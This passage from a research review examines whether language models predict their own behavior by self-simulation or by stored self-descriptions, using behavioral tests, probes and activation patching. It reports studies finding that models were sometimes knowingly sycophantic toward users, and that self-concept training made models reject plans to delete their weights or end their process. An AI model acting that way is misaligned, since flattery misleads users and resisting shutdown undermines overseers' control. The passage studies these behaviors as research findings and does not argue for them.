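
In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a close match between what models say and what they do. They asked five frontier models which of two donation recipients had the more positive impact on the world, for every pair among 72 recipients, and used the answers to rank the recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked the models which of two recipients to give the money to. The ranking from this advice correlated with the first ranking at 0.94 to 0.98.

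These correlations are far higher than any in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but the task is much easier. The models judged which recipient did more good, then recommended one to a user who wanted to donate. They didn't have to predict their own behavior, and a model that gave the same judgment both times would score almost perfectly without any self-knowledge.

The models' refusals are more informative, because the first question wasn't about refusing. All five models more often refused to give donation advice about recipients they had ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. A stated preference can therefore predict more than whether a model will repeat the same judgment.

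The link was weaker when the preference should have affected how well a model worked. Slama and colleagues gave five models true-or-false reading questions and told them that a correct answer would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

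Results for broader values and traits are also mixed. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, could only sometimes predict a model's behavior from its ranking of values. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior in tasks such as a card game. Only about 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would give (50 percent). But comparing directions tests whether models resemble people, and a trait that predicted a model's behavior in the opposite direction would still be informative about the model.

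The format of the question also affects the answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that forcing a model to choose between two options mixes its genuine preferences with other influences. Slama's donation questions forced such a choice, and the models often refused to answer, so the researchers had to prompt them to start their replies by agreeing to.

Slama's study also doesn't compare each model's ranking with other models' advice, so even a perfect correlation between a model's own ranking and advice wouldn't show that the preference is specific to that model. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which tested choices such as whose lives to save, found that preferences were "generally pretty similar across models". If models' preferences about donations are also similar, one model's ranking might predict another's advice almost as well as its own. Slama's data would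 allow a direct check, since all five models ranked recipients and gave advice about them.

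## Behavioral tests that tell the two routes apart

To find out how an agent made a prediction, researchers can change one thing, such as the size of the prize in Ana's coin flip, and see whether the prediction changes. The table lists six such changes and the result we expect from each method. The last column gives the main confound, another factor that could produce or hide the expected result.

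| What changes | Self-simulation | Abstract self-model | Generic agent theory | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer gets longer | Latent simulation becomes less accurate | Little change | Little change | Long answers vary more from run to run |
| An unusual detail alters the choice | Prediction changes too | No change, unless a stored fact covers the detail | Changes only if the detail affects agents in general | The agent may leave the detail out of the case it imagines |
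| The agent gets more time or computation | Improves until the simulation is complete | Little change | May improve | Extra reasoning also helps an agent apply a theory |
| The agent's behavior changes | Follows the new behavior | Describes the old behavior | No change | The stored facts may have changed too |
| The stored self-description changes | No change | Follows the new description | No change | The new description may change the behavior |
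| Another agent makes the prediction | Less accurate, unless its policy is similar | Less accurate, if it lacks the stored facts | Equally accurate | The result depends on how alike the two agents are |

### Longer answers, small details and extra time

A latent simulation has to reproduce every step that leads to the answer. Naphade and colleagues define short-term self-prediction as estimating a property of the next K steps of output, so K measures how far ahead the agent has to predict. Suppose a simulation picks the same word as the real run 95 percent of the time, and one wrong word spoils the result. It will reproduce a 2-word answer about 90 percent of the time, but a 20-word answer only about 36 percent of the time. A stored fact such as "I'm usually polite" doesn't become less accurate as the answer gets longer. However, if the agent's wording varies from run to run, a second real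 run will also differ from the first. Researchers should therefore run the agent twice and measure how often the outputs match before they attribute a failed prediction to the method.

The test with an unusual detail works best near the point where a choice switches. Ana accepts the bet once the prize passes $200, and if she simulates, her prediction should switch at about the same point. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, looked for such switching points in seven language models. The models made yes-or-no judgments from a few facts, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000. They ran every combination of facts, 1,920 in the income task, so they knew where each model's answer switched. They asked each model for the smallest change to the facts that would have changed its answer.

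When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the model's answer in the income task, only 36 percent of the proposed changes worked on average. When they didn't ask for the smallest change, 97 percent worked, but the changes were usually much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the biggest house available, with the maximum number of floors, bathrooms and bedrooms. It could have done this just by knowing that bigger houses cost more.

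If the models had accurately simulated their answers to the smaller changes, they should have found that many of those changes made no difference. But this test is harder than asking about one particular change, because the model has to search for a switching point as well as predict its answers. The models may also have misunderstood the question. In 30 samples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It often described the system making the judgments as if it were another model.

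Extra computation should help a simulation that would otherwise stop too early, but it should do little for a lookup. The response-time experiments on people's knowledge of their traits relied on a similar difference. Mayne's team told DeepSeek-R1 70B to use its written reasoning to consider several changes and predict its answer to each. In the house-price task, the share of proposed changes that worked rose only from 21 to 23 percent, and the written predictions were often wrong. Even a large improvement would have been hard to interpret, because Blandfort and Pawar found that reasoning helped GPT-5.5 predict AI agents in general more than it helped the model predict itself.

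### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe and a risky option on 100 prompts and takes the safe one on 80. If it consults a stored fact, "I play safe", it predicts "safe" every time and is right 80 times. If it simulates each choice, and each simulation matches the real choice with probability 0.9, it is right 90 times on average.

The 20 risky choices separate the methods much better than these totals do. The stored fact gets all of them wrong, while the simulation gets 0.9 × 20 = 18 right on average.

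Suppose researchers retrain the agent to play safe on only 30 prompts, without changing the stored fact. A lookup of that fact is then right 30 times. The simulation runs the new policy, so it still averages 90 correct. If the researchers instead leave the original behavior alone and change the fact to "I take risks", a lookup is right only 20 times, and the simulation again averages 90.

An agent could also rely on the generic theory that agents play safe. Like the agent with the stored fact, it would score 80 at first, get none of the risky choices right, and fall to 30 after the retraining. Only changing the stored fact separates the two. The agent using the generic theory would still score 80, because that theory isn't about this agent in particular.

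These contrasts are weaker when the agent knows more detailed facts about itself. Suppose the safe option pays almost nothing on 25 of the 100 prompts, and the agent originally takes the risky option on 18 of these and on 2 of the other 75. If it predicts its choices from the fact "I play safe unless the safe option pays almost nothing", it is right 18 + 73 = 91 times and predicts 18 of the 20 risky choices. These two measures can't distinguish its predictions from those of a simulation.

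Retraining still separates them, but less sharply. If the retrained agent takes the risky option on all 25 low-paying prompts and on 45 of the others, the conditional fact predicts its choice correctly 25 + 30 = 55 times. An agent that simulated a random half of the prompts and applied "I play safe" to the rest would average 60 correct predictions, so a middling score has more than one explanation.

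| Basis of the prediction | Original behavior | The 20 risky choices | After retraining | After changing the stored fact to "I take risks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-simulation | 90 | 18 | 90 | 90 |
| "I play safe" | 80 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| "Agents play safe" | 80 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| "I play safe unless the safe option pays almost nothing" | 91 | 18 | 55 | 20 |
| The same conditional rule about agents in general | 91 | 18 | 55 | 91 |

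The example assumes that retraining changes only the behavior. That may not have been true of GPT-4o in the 2024 experiment, where its predictions shifted to match its new behavior.

In the same example, the result of cross-prediction depends heavily on the choice of outsider. Suppose a second agent predicts the first by simulating its own choice, also with 90 percent accuracy. If the two agents make the same choice on 95 of the 100 prompts, the outsider averages 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86 correct predictions, only 4 fewer than the first agent gets for itself. (The second term counts prompts where the agents differ but a mistaken simulation happens to give the right answer.) If they agree on only 70 prompts, the outsider averages 66. The first agent's advantage grows from 4 to 24 points, even though its self-knowledge has not changed.

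One way to control for similarity is to use the same model as the outsider. In their temperature experiment, Song and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the model judge the temperature from the prompt and the finished sentence. Since both copies have the same weights, any advantage for the copy that wrote the sentence would have to come from the run that produced it. This control is too strict for a test of self-simulation, because a fresh copy can simulate the model's answer as well as the original can.

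### Asking a copy that lacks the information

A simulation can also fail because it starts from the wrong situation. In January 2026, Christian and Mazor studied this with the loan approvals and similar decisions described in the first section. They wrote 65 scenarios, each in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus a version that mentioned neither. A model's answer to this last version is its blind answer. They tested whether Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 could work out their blind answers after seeing a version that stated race and gender.

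The researchers measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A gap of 1 between two answers means their odds differ by a factor of about 2.7. The table gives the average gap between a model's answer to a full version and its blind answer.

| What the model received with the full version | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
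| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The version without race and gender, and an instruction to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The models' answers were furthest from their blind answers when the researchers asked for the blind answers directly. A large gap doesn't always mean a different decision, since moving from a hesitant "yes" to a confident one also produces a gap. But Qwen did become much more likely to say "yes", particularly where its blind answer was "no".

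The last row shows the input problem most clearly. If s is the full scenario and s′ is the same scenario without race and gender, the blind answer is π(s′). But the model's policy ran on a longer text that contained both s′ and s, which appeared earlier in the conversation. An instruction to disregard s doesn't remove it from the input.

A fresh copy of the model can receive s′ alone. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to such a copy, which is a form of written-out simulation. When asked to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35 percent of the time and Qwen used it 8 percent of the time. The models had trouble preparing the copy's input, even though the copy was a perfect simulator. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender explicitly in its calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 18 percent of them. Some calls also omitted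 the question, as if the copy could read the earlier conversation.

The researchers therefore removed the information themselves and gave the models the copy's reply. With that reply, the models' answers came close to the blind ones and no longer significantly favored any group.

The copy's accuracy is expected, because the researchers had defined the blind answer as the model's response to the same text. The experiment adds a comparison in which the weights stay the same and only the input differs. The models had the right policy but lacked the right input, as did the hungry office workers choosing next week's snack.

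The models may have applied a theory of what a fair decision-maker would say, rather than trying and failing to simulate their blind answers. Such a theory could explain Qwen's shift toward "yes". Researchers could check this by asking the models what a fair person would decide and comparing the two sets of answers.

In a second experiment, the models took sides in 60 disputes between the user and someone else, such as a roommate. The blind copy saw the same two accounts, labeled with random letters so it couldn't tell which was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when the verdict favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. An agent may therefore override a correct simulation and give an incorrect report.

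### People who pretend not to know

People can't question a copy of themselves, but they face the same problem when they try to disregard something they know. Mazor et al. had 1,001 adults play Battleship or Hangman, sometimes normally and sometimes with the solution on the screen while acting as if they couldn't see it.

Hangman players were good at pretending not to know the word. They made more wrong guesses on words that were harder to guess in normal games, and the ranking of words by difficulty was almost the same in pretend and normal games, with a correlation of 0.97. Other participants who watched replays couldn't tell pretend games from normal ones.

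But the solution still influenced some of their guesses. In one game, players had to complete a six-letter fruit name with only its three A's filled in. Among those playing normally, 90 percent guessed B or N, the letters that complete "banana". So did 78 percent of the pretenders who knew the word was "banana", but only 29 percent of those who knew it was "papaya". Many in the "papaya" group therefore failed to predict that "banana" would have come to mind.

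Pretend games were also more alike than real ones, and pretenders in Battleship exaggerated the timing differences between hits and misses. Both patterns support the researchers' view that pretenders simulate a simplified version of themselves. This view doesn't fit any one column of the first table. Pretenders' guesses followed the difficulty of the word, as we would expect from a simulation, but they also relied on what a typical game looks like, as a stored theory would suggest.

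### Changing what an agent believes about itself

In the worked example, changing the stored fact was the only way to separate a belief about oneself from the same belief about agents in general. Nichols and colleagues proposed a related test, based on whether people's knowledge or ignorance of psychology affects their predictions. A limited search found no study that changes a language model's self-description, holds its behavior fixed, and then scores its predictions case by case.

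Holding the behavior fixed may be difficult. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the process currently running. They filtered out any text that expressed a preference, intention or value judgment, but the training still changed the models' choices. Models that had learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace and delete those weights. Those that had learned to identify with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject a plan to end it. Most of their other rejection rates fell, so the models had not become more protective in general.

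If changing "I play safe" to "I take risks" had a similar effect, the agent in the example might choose the risky option on 70 prompts. Looking up the new fact would then give the right prediction 70 times instead of 20, much closer to the simulation's 90. The effect may be weaker for a fact about risk, however. A model that has learned that it ends when its weights disappear has an obvious reason to object to their deletion, but learning "I take risks" may not give the agent as clear a reason to change its choices.

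*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) suggests that the problem isn't limited to beliefs about survival. In the study, models learned to react as a person with a particular belief would. The training also changed their behavior on unrelated tasks, and this effect reappeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

Researchers can also change a model's self-description without training, by assigning the model a persona in the prompt. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), personas made models' self-reports more stable but did not restore their link to behavior. This shows that self-reports can fail to match behavior, but because the persona is part of the input, researchers would still have to check that it left the behavior unchanged.

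Kocielnik and colleagues came closest to running the missing experiment. They used vectors from personality descriptions to change models' self-reports, but the vectors had no clear effect on how the models played two risky games, even at eight times the usual strength. However, the questionnaires asked about personality and risky activities in general, not about what the model would do at a particular point in a game.

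Researchers could apply a vector that makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker, ask how many cards it would flip in each of many games, and compare the predictions with its actual play. If the predictions were riskier than its play, the model would seem to be relying on its altered self-description. If they still matched its play from game to game, simulation would be more likely. The vector might also make the model favor any answer that sounds risky, whoever the question is about. To check for this, the researchers could apply the same vector and ask the model to predict another model's play. A changed belief about itself should affect those predictions much less.

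## What probes and interventions show inside the network

Behavioral tests compare a model's predictions with its behavior, so they give only indirect evidence of how the model made those predictions. In models with public weights, researchers can also examine the computation itself. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it simulates the continuation "Fuji" to answer, some middle layer should represent that word before later layers represent the letter "u". Researchers could look for this order with linear probes or the logit lens.

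They could then give the model another unfinished sentence that it would complete with "Everest", and copy the activations that represent "Everest" into the run about Mount Fuji. If the model works out the character from the word it would have written, it should now answer "v".

Patching is essential because a language model predicts the next word at every point in the text it reads, so "Fuji" would probably be readable from the activations at the word "Mount" even if the model's report didn't depend on it. A model that relied on a stored fact or a generic theory could also have "Fuji" in its activations, but replacing that word there shouldn't change its report.

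The copied activations might also carry only the letter "v". To check, researchers could apply the same patch and ask for other properties, such as the first letter or the number of letters. If the activations represent the whole word, all these answers should change to fit "Everest". Researchers could also swap in "Rushmore", which has the same second letter as "Fuji". This should change the model's answer about the first letter but not the second.

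A limited search found no study that runs this complete test on a model's predictions about itself. The patching experiment in Introspect-Bench replaced an attention pattern, not a would-be answer. But several studies have run parts of the test.

### Features of an answer before its first word

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested how much of a reply can be predicted from a model's activations before it starts writing. They recorded the activations of eight small open models at the end of a prompt, let the models reply, and trained small probes to predict features of the replies from the activations. In one task, a model continued a story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and the probe had to predict which animal. In another, the model explained its reasoning before choosing an answer, and the probe had to predict the choice. Other probes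 predicted the length of a reply or the number of steps in a solution.

The probes did better than chance on all six features the researchers tried, even on prompts from a different dataset. Length was most readable in the middle layers and the choice of animal in later ones.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used similar signals to save computation. They trained linear probes on layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B to predict which answer the model would give after writing an explanation. When a probe's confidence was high, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the explanation. Across 27 datasets, this reduced computation by 65 percent on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. Probes could also predict refusals. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, they made high-confidence predictions in 83 percent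 of cases, and more than 90 percent of those predictions were right.

*Looking Inward* had found that models can't predict the length of their own replies, even after training on questions about themselves. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate how many tokens they would write, then compared those estimates with the probes' predictions. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, but the probes were far more accurate. The researchers compared rankings, so a model that overestimated every length by the same amount could still have scored well.

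So a model's activations can contain information about its reply that is missing from its self-reports. The comparison favors the probes, however, because they were trained on many labeled examples, while the models received only an instruction or a few examples.

*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes separate networks that read a model's activations at the prompt and forecast its activations while it answers. Probes for behaviors such as deception still detect a signal in these forecasts. But because these networks are separate from the model, their success doesn't show that the model uses the same information to predict itself.

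### What the prompt alone gives away

Some features of a reply are easy to guess from the prompt. A request for an essay usually leads to a long answer, so a probe might predict the length by detecting the request, not the model's plans.

Singh and colleagues show how to control for this. They re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups by a number computed from a model's activations. Ji-An's team gave the model some sentences with their group labels and had it label new ones. Because the groups came from the model's activations, the team took its success as evidence that it could monitor those activations.

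Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. The probes matched or exceeded the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, so the task didn't require access to the activations that defined the groups.

In another version, the researchers chose groups that still came from the activations but had no connection to the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always naming the larger group. Apparently it had been learning which kinds of sentence belonged together, which a reader with no access to its activations could also have done.

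They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report how strongly they hold a belief. In one example, a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France but receives text claiming it is Rome. Researchers had sorted such cases into three groups by the relative strength of the two beliefs inside the model, and the model had to name the group. Two models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, while probes that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50 to 57 percent of the time.

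These experiments are about reports on internal states, so they don't refute the findings on future answers. They do suggest a missing comparison between probes on the embeddings and probes on later layers. If the embedding probes predicted the length of a reply or the choice of animal just as well, much of the apparent planning would be information already in the question. Even if the later layers did better, the model might not use what the probes found there.

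### Readable information that has no effect

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a clear case of information that a probe can read but most models don't use. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second line. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could often read the coming rhyme word at the line break, before the model began the second line.

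The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of the second lines switched to the new rhyme, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. These two models switched only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they probably attended directly to that word when producing the rhyme. The information at the line break may have been a by-product of attention to the earlier word.

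Information about "Fuji" inside a model may have little effect on its self-prediction, just as information about the rhyme at the line break had little effect on Qwen's second line. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what can be concluded from the presence of information in a network.

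Ma and Rui found that, in ordinary text, probes became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each word was. Broad features of a reply may therefore be available early while most of its wording is not. This would fit the finding that self-prediction works for a character in the first word or two but fails for the third word.

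An accurate report can also be causally unrelated to what it describes. For example, someone could report what her kitchen clock shows by checking her phone, and she would be right until someone changed the clock. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. To test for it in language models, they trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active one of its neurons had been at a particular word. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the real values.

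The researchers then changed the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in the second layer, the model's reports often followed the change, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, the reports generally didn't follow it unless the word came at the very end of the text. The model must have been estimating these late-layer values from other information, such as the words it had read.

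Tang and colleagues removed most of the bypass by including changed values in training, so that the model could succeed only by reading the neuron itself. This also improved its reports on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of training.

Late layers can also be a problem for latent simulation. Within a forward pass, information at one token can reach later tokens only through higher layers. If "Fuji" appears only near the top of the network, the model has few layers left to work out the second letter.

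### A report that depends on an intended answer

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes an experiment close to the patching half of the direct test. Llama-3.1-70B had to answer a question that left it free to choose a topic, then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The researchers had found that the model stores its intended topic in its activations at the user's question. They replaced the stored topic with one from another prompt, which changed the model's apparent intention but not the text of the answer.

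The model's verdict depended on whether the stored topic matched the answer. It could apparently compare what it had intended to say with the actual text, and its report changed when the researchers changed the stored intention.

This shows that an intended answer can affect a report, but the task differs from self-prediction because the model was judging an answer that already existed. To predict itself, it would have to represent an answer it never gives and work out some property of that answer.

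### Answers and explanations that change together

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had learned to say how its answers would change if a hint or other detail were removed. As its behavior drifted, its explanations mostly changed to match.

One possible reason is that the model had learned to produce its explanations with the same computation that produces its answers. To test this, the researchers made pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of the two. They copied activations from the run on one question into the run on the other, one layer and token at a time. They did this once while the model answered the questions and once while it explained what the hint had done.

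They measured each effect as (patched − target)/(source − target), using the model's scores for its possible outputs. Suppose a score is −2 in the target run, 2 in the source run and −1 after patching. The effect is (−1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.25, which means the patch moved the score a quarter of the way from its target value to its source value.

Across all combinations of layer and token, the effect on the answer and the effect on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, so largely the same activations mattered for both. The correlation was only 0.527 in the model trained without a penalty for changing its behavior, whose explanations had not changed to match its drifting behavior.

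The original Qwen model, which had no explanation training, showed a correlation of 0.20. This figure is less informative because the model got only 14 to 18 percent of explanations right, depending on the task, even when it saw examples. The correlation may be low just because the model couldn't do the task.

Guo and colleagues also trained a second copy of the original Qwen model on the first trained model's behavior and on explanations of that behavior. The second model explained the first model's behavior correctly 78.5 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for the first model itself. The second model's explanations fit its own behavior better than they fit the first model's behavior, which it had been trained to explain. This comparison controls for similarity more strictly than one between GPT-4o and Llama, and the model explaining itself still had an advantage. We would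 expect this result if each model was using its own current answers.

However, an important limitation of the 0.89 correlation is that the researchers measured how patching affected the answer with the hint, while an explanation states what the answer would be without it. If the model simulates the case without the hint, the effect on the hint-free answer should be the relevant one.

Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with hint-free answers. When they took activations from a question where removing the hint would change the answer and copied them into a question where it wouldn't, the effects on the hint-free answer and on the explanation were correlated, but they were not correlated when the activations were copied in the other direction. The effects were also about half as large. This analysis was noisier because the prompts for the answer and the explanation no longer shared the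 tokens being patched. The researchers don't know why the two directions differed.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to the direct test, but the researchers patched the answering and explaining runs separately and compared the effects. They didn't copy a new hint-free answer into an explaining run to see whether the model would report that answer instead.

### Choices first, accurate reports later

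In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how a link develops between a model's behavior and its reports about that behavior. They used the earlier task in which a model makes choices for fictional characters with random preferences and separately reports how heavily it weighs each attribute. They trained open models only on the choices.

Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. The researchers compared a version of the model saved early in training with one saved later.

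| Version of the model | Match between its choices and the intended preferences | Match between its reports and its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early (checkpoint 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late (checkpoint 3,000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Both columns are correlations. The early version already had most of the preferences, so accurate reports evidently required something more. To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer. In the late version, the preferences were lost five or six layers earlier, which suggests that training had moved them to earlier layers.

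Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether it matters which layers are trained. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, couldn't report its preferences accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, but training only later layers didn't help. They suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for the parts of the network that put information into words to use it.

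Two results complicate this account. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, accurate reports didn't emerge after a delay, though in a version that reported accurately, the preferences were again in earlier layers. And when Qwen3-32B could reason in writing before it reported, its accuracy stayed fairly high throughout training. Perhaps written reasoning let it access preferences that it couldn't use in a single pass, or imagine some choices and infer the preferences from them. The researchers tested written reasoning in only one training run and didn't examine what the model wrote.

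To compare accurate and inaccurate reporters more closely, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, but one was attached to the early version of the model and the other to the late version. All 64 adapters led to good choices, but only those on the late version led to accurate reports.

The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, then computed the similarity between the two sets of contributions. A similarity of 1 means that both tasks rely on the parts in the same proportions, and 0 means no overall relation. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

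In the accurate reporters, choices and reports both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reports also relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49. The preferences that guided those choices apparently had their main effect too late in the network for the reports to use them.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

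The groups clearly differ, but their scores overlap too much to classify a single model reliably. Every accurate reporter was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so some other difference between the versions could have affected the similarity.

Comparing characters within one version avoids this problem. Across 100 characters, the early version's accuracy in reporting a character's preferences had a correlation of only 0.197 with similarity (95 percent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). Similarity may therefore be of little help in judging which of a model's reports to trust.

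### What shared machinery can prove

If a model uses the same parts to act and to report, the report probably doesn't come from a separate description that happens to be correct, or from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. But the model could still be either running its policy on an imagined case or reading a stored preference that the policy also uses.

Suppose a model gives ceiling height a weight of 80 when it chooses condos for Macbeth. To choose, it retrieves that weight, combines it with the others and compares the condos. To report how much ceiling height matters, it could retrieve the same weight and write it down without simulating a choice. Altering the weight would then change both the choice and the report. Direct retrieval is the more natural reading of the results on preferences, since a single simulated choice would reveal little about any one weight.

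The explanations in Guo and colleagues' experiments fit simulation better, because each one names a particular answer. The model could still rely partly on a simpler signal, its confidence. When it is unsure of an answer, it is more likely to follow a hint, so the same measure of confidence could affect both its answer and its report that the hint made a difference. But confidence alone wouldn't be enough to identify which answer it would have given without the hint.

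The table shows how interventions on different parts of the process could separate these accounts.

| What the researchers replace | Running the policy | Reading a preference that the policy uses | Consulting a separate self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference behind the choice | Report changes | Report changes | No change |
| The would-be choice, but not the preference | Report changes | No change | No change |
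| The separate self-description | No change | No change | Report changes |

The evidence for shared machinery can't distinguish between the middle two columns. To distinguish them, researchers would have to replace the would-be choice without changing the preference.

Researchers could do this with the earlier example of Macbeth, who chooses the smaller condo although its ceiling is lower. If they listed the larger condo as option A and the smaller one as option B, the model would choose B. If they reversed the order, it would choose A. The preferences and the condos would be the same in both prompts, and only the letter of the choice would differ.

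The researchers could copy the activations that represent "A" from the reversed prompt into the original one. After confirming that this patch makes the model choose the larger condo, they would apply it while asking, "Does the condo you would choose have the higher ceiling?" If the model simulates its choice, its answer should switch from no to yes. If it answers from Macbeth's preferences without working out a choice, the patch should have no effect.

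A positive result would be strong evidence of latent simulation, but Singh and colleagues argue that simulation doesn't require a model to monitor itself. A model that classifies a review as favorable or unfavorable also reads the result from its own activations, yet no one takes this as evidence of introspection. To get from "Fuji" to "u", a model needs only information about the word's spelling, not a representation of "Fuji" as something it would output.

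Researchers could learn more by applying the same patch while the model predicts a different model's answer. Blandfort and Pawar suspected that a model starts working out its own answer whichever model the question is about. If so, the patch should change its predictions about both itself and the other model. If the patch changed only the prediction about itself, the model would be using its own would-be answer as evidence only about itself.
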